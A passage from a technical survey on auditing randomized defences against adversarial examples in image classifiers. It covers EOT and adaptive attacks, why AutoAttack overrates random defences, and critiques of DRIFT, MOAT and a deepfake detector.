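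The version that Tramèr and colleagues tested averages the logits over 15 such blends. Blending shrinks the perturbation r to 0.6 · r, and the designers expected the shift towards a different picture to disrupt the remaining perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the designers reported 63.4% accuracy against an attack that didn't account for the defence and roughly 57% against their adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of the small gap.

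The designers' code ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If each run fails, the averaged perturbation is unlikely to do much better. Tramèr and colleagues instead put the blending inside the attack, drew new images at each of 50 steps, and computed the gradient through all 15 blends. Accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same network without mixup inference scored 42.5%, so almost all the benefit disappeared.

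Averaging gradients also strengthened the attack on ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. A 200-step PGD attack without averaging left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step lowered this to 15%. ME-Net's original evaluation used many restarts, which do not reduce the noise in each gradient.

### More steps, more draws and other attacks

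Another of the thirteen cases is a defence that combines several networks, which had 48% accuracy in the original test. Tripling the attack's step size lowered this to 26%, using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and using 250 lowered it to 10%. More steps made no further difference, but three restarts per image lowered accuracy to 7%, so 10% was not the true figure. Tramèr and colleagues then tried an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and to 0% when repeated a few times.

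A curve that levels off therefore shows only that one attack has reached its limit. Plain EOT had also levelled off on the tuned random mixture. An audit should include at least one attack that works differently and, for a random defence, at least one that uses momentum. The tester also has to choose between restarts by their average result over fresh random draws, because a restart can do well on a single draw by luck.

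Thorough tests can take a lot of computation. *ADBM* (2024) reports that a reliable attack on one image protected by a diffusion model required 400,000 runs of the denoising network. Under that attack, lengthening the denoising process did not make the defence significantly more robust. A colour change adds almost no computation to each run of the classifier, so even 1,000 attack steps with ten random draws each are practical.

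### How AutoAttack overrates a random defence

AutoAttack, which is designed for networks without randomness, runs four attacks in turn: two versions of AutoPGD, FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image, and the gradient-free Square attack. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues applied it to their tuned mixture on Imagenette with a budget of 16/255, averaging over ten draws and leaving the other settings at their defaults.

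| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack, setting for random networks | 88.6 |
| AutoAttack, standard setting | 85.5 |
| PGD with plain EOT | 70.8 |
| Purpose-built attack | 6.3 |

AutoAttack's setting for random networks, which uses two gradient attacks with 20 random draws per step, was hardly more effective than no attack. A designer who trusted AutoAttack would have reported more than twice the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network, which scored 37.1% at the same budget.

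One cause is early stopping. To save time, an attack usually stops working on an image as soon as the network mislabels it. One error is enough if the network is fixed, because the same image will always get the same label, but a random network may have made the error by chance. Suppose the network mislabels a barely altered image in 2% of draws. An attack that checks a hundred such images has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error. It then stops and returns an image that the network labels correctly in 98% of new draws.

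But early stopping cannot be the main cause. Sitawarin and colleagues also counted an image as defeated if the network mislabelled it at any point in the process, and accuracy was still 77.3%. The network never mislabelled the images in that 77.3%, so AutoAttack never stopped early on them. It used all its steps and failed, while the purpose-built attack defeated nearly all of them. AutoAttack's designers had optimised it for speed, and it probably could not handle the noisy gradients as a result.

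The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 61.1% under AutoAttack and 29.9% under the purpose-built attack. Plain EOT beat AutoAttack there too, reducing accuracy to 33.8%. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore poor evidence that a random defence works, although low accuracy is still good evidence that it doesn't.

### Exact gradients and larger budgets

The re-test of BaRT showed that approximate gradients can greatly overstate robustness. A test of random brightness doesn't need them. A tester can check the gradient code by keeping the random draw fixed, moving the image a tiny distance along the gradient, and comparing the actual change in the loss with the predicted one.

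Enlarging the perturbation budget tests the whole attack. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all the images identical. No network can then do better than chance on average, and an attacker who chooses a misleading picture instead of grey should bring accuracy to zero. If accuracy levels off at, say, 20% as the budget grows, the attack is missing perturbations that must exist, and its results at 8/255 are also unreliable.

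Tramèr and colleagues applied this reasoning to a defence for speech recognition. The designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, although an attacker could have drowned out the speech. The new attack succeeded on every recording. The largest change to each recording had a median size of 46 units, on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

### The same model without randomness

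A tester can measure what the randomness contributes by switching off the transformation, or by keeping it and reusing the same random draws for every classification. Lucas and colleagues reused the same draws in three random defences on CIFAR-10. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once each answer combined about five noisy copies of the image. For a defence that refines noisy images with an energy-based model, the two versions performed nearly identically.

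DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, gave a less clear result. Under AutoPGD, it scored 67% with one noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Three patterns were enough to make it as robust as it was with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising.

The gap of 21 points could mean that randomness helps, or only that AutoPGD works poorly under noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites a broad re-evaluation in which the gains from diffusion models turned out to be overestimated, which makes the weakness of AutoPGD the more likely explanation. A drop in accuracy after removing the randomness therefore doesn't prove that the randomness works, but it is a reason to try stronger attacks on the random version.

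Switching off the transformation also shows how much of the robustness comes from training. ME-Net trains its classifier on images with deleted and reconstructed pixels. Tramèr and colleagues attacked that classifier alone and could not push its accuracy below 10%, so most of the 15% accuracy that the full defence kept under attack probably came from the training. They conclude that randomness rarely improves a defence unless it is included for a principled reason.

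Lucas and colleagues recommend that defences against attackers who know the model avoid randomness where possible. This advice does not apply to query attacks, where random transformations worked better than fixed ones in tests by Ali and colleagues.

### DRIFT

*DRIFT*, published in September 2025, makes the strongest recent claim for a random defence. Guesmi and Shafique place four small filters in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and train the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. The filters are learned image operations rather than brightness changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 4/255. All the adaptive attacks average over random draws.

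| Network | Clean | Unaware PGD | Adaptive PGD, exact gradients | Adaptive PGD, identity or average pooling in the backward pass | Adaptive AutoAttack, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7 | 76.2 | 53.8 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0 | 76.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 49.7 |
| DeiT-S | 82.4 | 76.7 | 48.2 | 57.2 | 48.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 56.7 | 64.2 | 54.9 |

BaRT scored between 5% and 11% under adaptive PGD in the same study, and between 0% and 9% under adaptive AutoAttack. DRIFT passes some of the checks, because Guesmi and Shafique attacked the full defence and the adaptive attacks were much more effective than the one that didn't account for it. However, when they discuss the adaptive results, they highlight the 60.2% for ResNet-v2, which comes from an attack that approximates gradients the attacker could compute exactly. The fair figure is therefore 50.1%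 or less.

The evidence is weakest on the number of steps and draws. The adaptive attacks took 40 steps, but accuracy on the tuned Imagenette mixture began to level off only after more than 1,000 steps. DRIFT's accuracy also kept falling when Guesmi and Shafique raised the number of draws from 10 to 20.

They also checked the gradients by comparing the predicted slope along random directions with the measured slope. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they take as evidence that the gradients are informative. But the gradient's median length was only 1.67. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for this network, the typical slope along a random direction is 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. The mismatch was as large as the slope, so the check provides little evidence about whether the gradient was right. The check also used the same random draws on both sides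 of each comparison, so it could not have detected noise between draws.

Accuracy under adaptive PGD on ResNet-v2 was 53.8% with the two training terms that separate the gradients and 3.7% without them, so the separation clearly weakens this attack. It may have removed most of the perturbations that work across all the filters, or it may only have made them harder to find. If each classification uses one of the four filters at random, a re-test could largely settle which with little compute. The attack would use the exact average over all four filters at each step and run for several thousand steps with momentum. No independent re-test is known as of October 2026.

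### MOAT

*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) defends against a different kind of attack, which slows down vision transformers. These networks split an image into patches, called tokens, and some save computation by dropping unimportant ones. The attack alters the image so that the network keeps more tokens. MOAT resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, applies a median filter, and compresses the result as a JPEG.

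On DeiT-Small, dropping tokens cuts the work per image from 4.54 to 3.12 billion operations. The attack raised this to 3.98 billion, and MOAT reduced it to 3.26 billion. MOAT also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 83.5% to 76.5% on DeiT-Small and from 79.0% to 67.4% on the smaller DeiT-Tiny.

The attacker in these tests knew the network and its rule for dropping tokens, but computed the perturbation as if MOAT did not exist. Goyal and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about MOAT. They only argue that random resizing would force such an attacker to average over many random draws, which would take much more computation, and that the rounding in JPEG compression would block the attacker's gradients.

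There are known ways around both obstacles. Against random resizing and padding, ordinary PGD needed only 200 gradient computations per image, fewer than the 500 steps in Goyal and colleagues' attack. BPDA deals with the rounding, and in the *DRIFT* experiments an attack combining it with EOT reduced accuracy under JPEG compression to 0% on all four networks. Those attacks aimed to change the label, not the amount of computation, so they do not prove that MOAT would fail. However, its argument about the computation an attack requires does need to be tested by experiment. The figures for MOAT come only from its designers, and it is unclear whether anyone has re-tested the defence since it appeared in August 2026.

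### A deepfake detector with random gamma

The detector in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, December 2025) makes three copies of each picture with small random changes to gamma (a photometric transformation), cropping, size and JPEG compression, and averages the logits.

The detector was tested on 240 pictures, unaltered and with each of six kinds of edit, including recompression, added grain and a mild gamma change. With a decision threshold chosen to protect the worst case, accuracy was at least 99.2% in every condition. But none of the edits was chosen by using the detector's gradients or by searching for a perturbation that would fool it, and the detector had been trained on the same kinds of edit. The result shows that the detector tolerates ordinary image processing, which matters for pictures from social media, but it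 doesn't show whether the detector is robust to adversarial images.

Fatima and colleagues argue that averaging over random copies makes it harder for an attack to carry over from one copy to another. They cite the random transformations of Chuan Guo and co-workers as a practical blueprint, although EOT and BPDA had reduced the strongest of those defences to 0% accuracy in 2018. Training on gamma changes should also weaken any protection the random gamma gives. Here too, it is unclear whether anyone else has tested the detector. A first test could run PGD for a few hundred steps, with new random changes at each step and BPDA for the JPEG compression.
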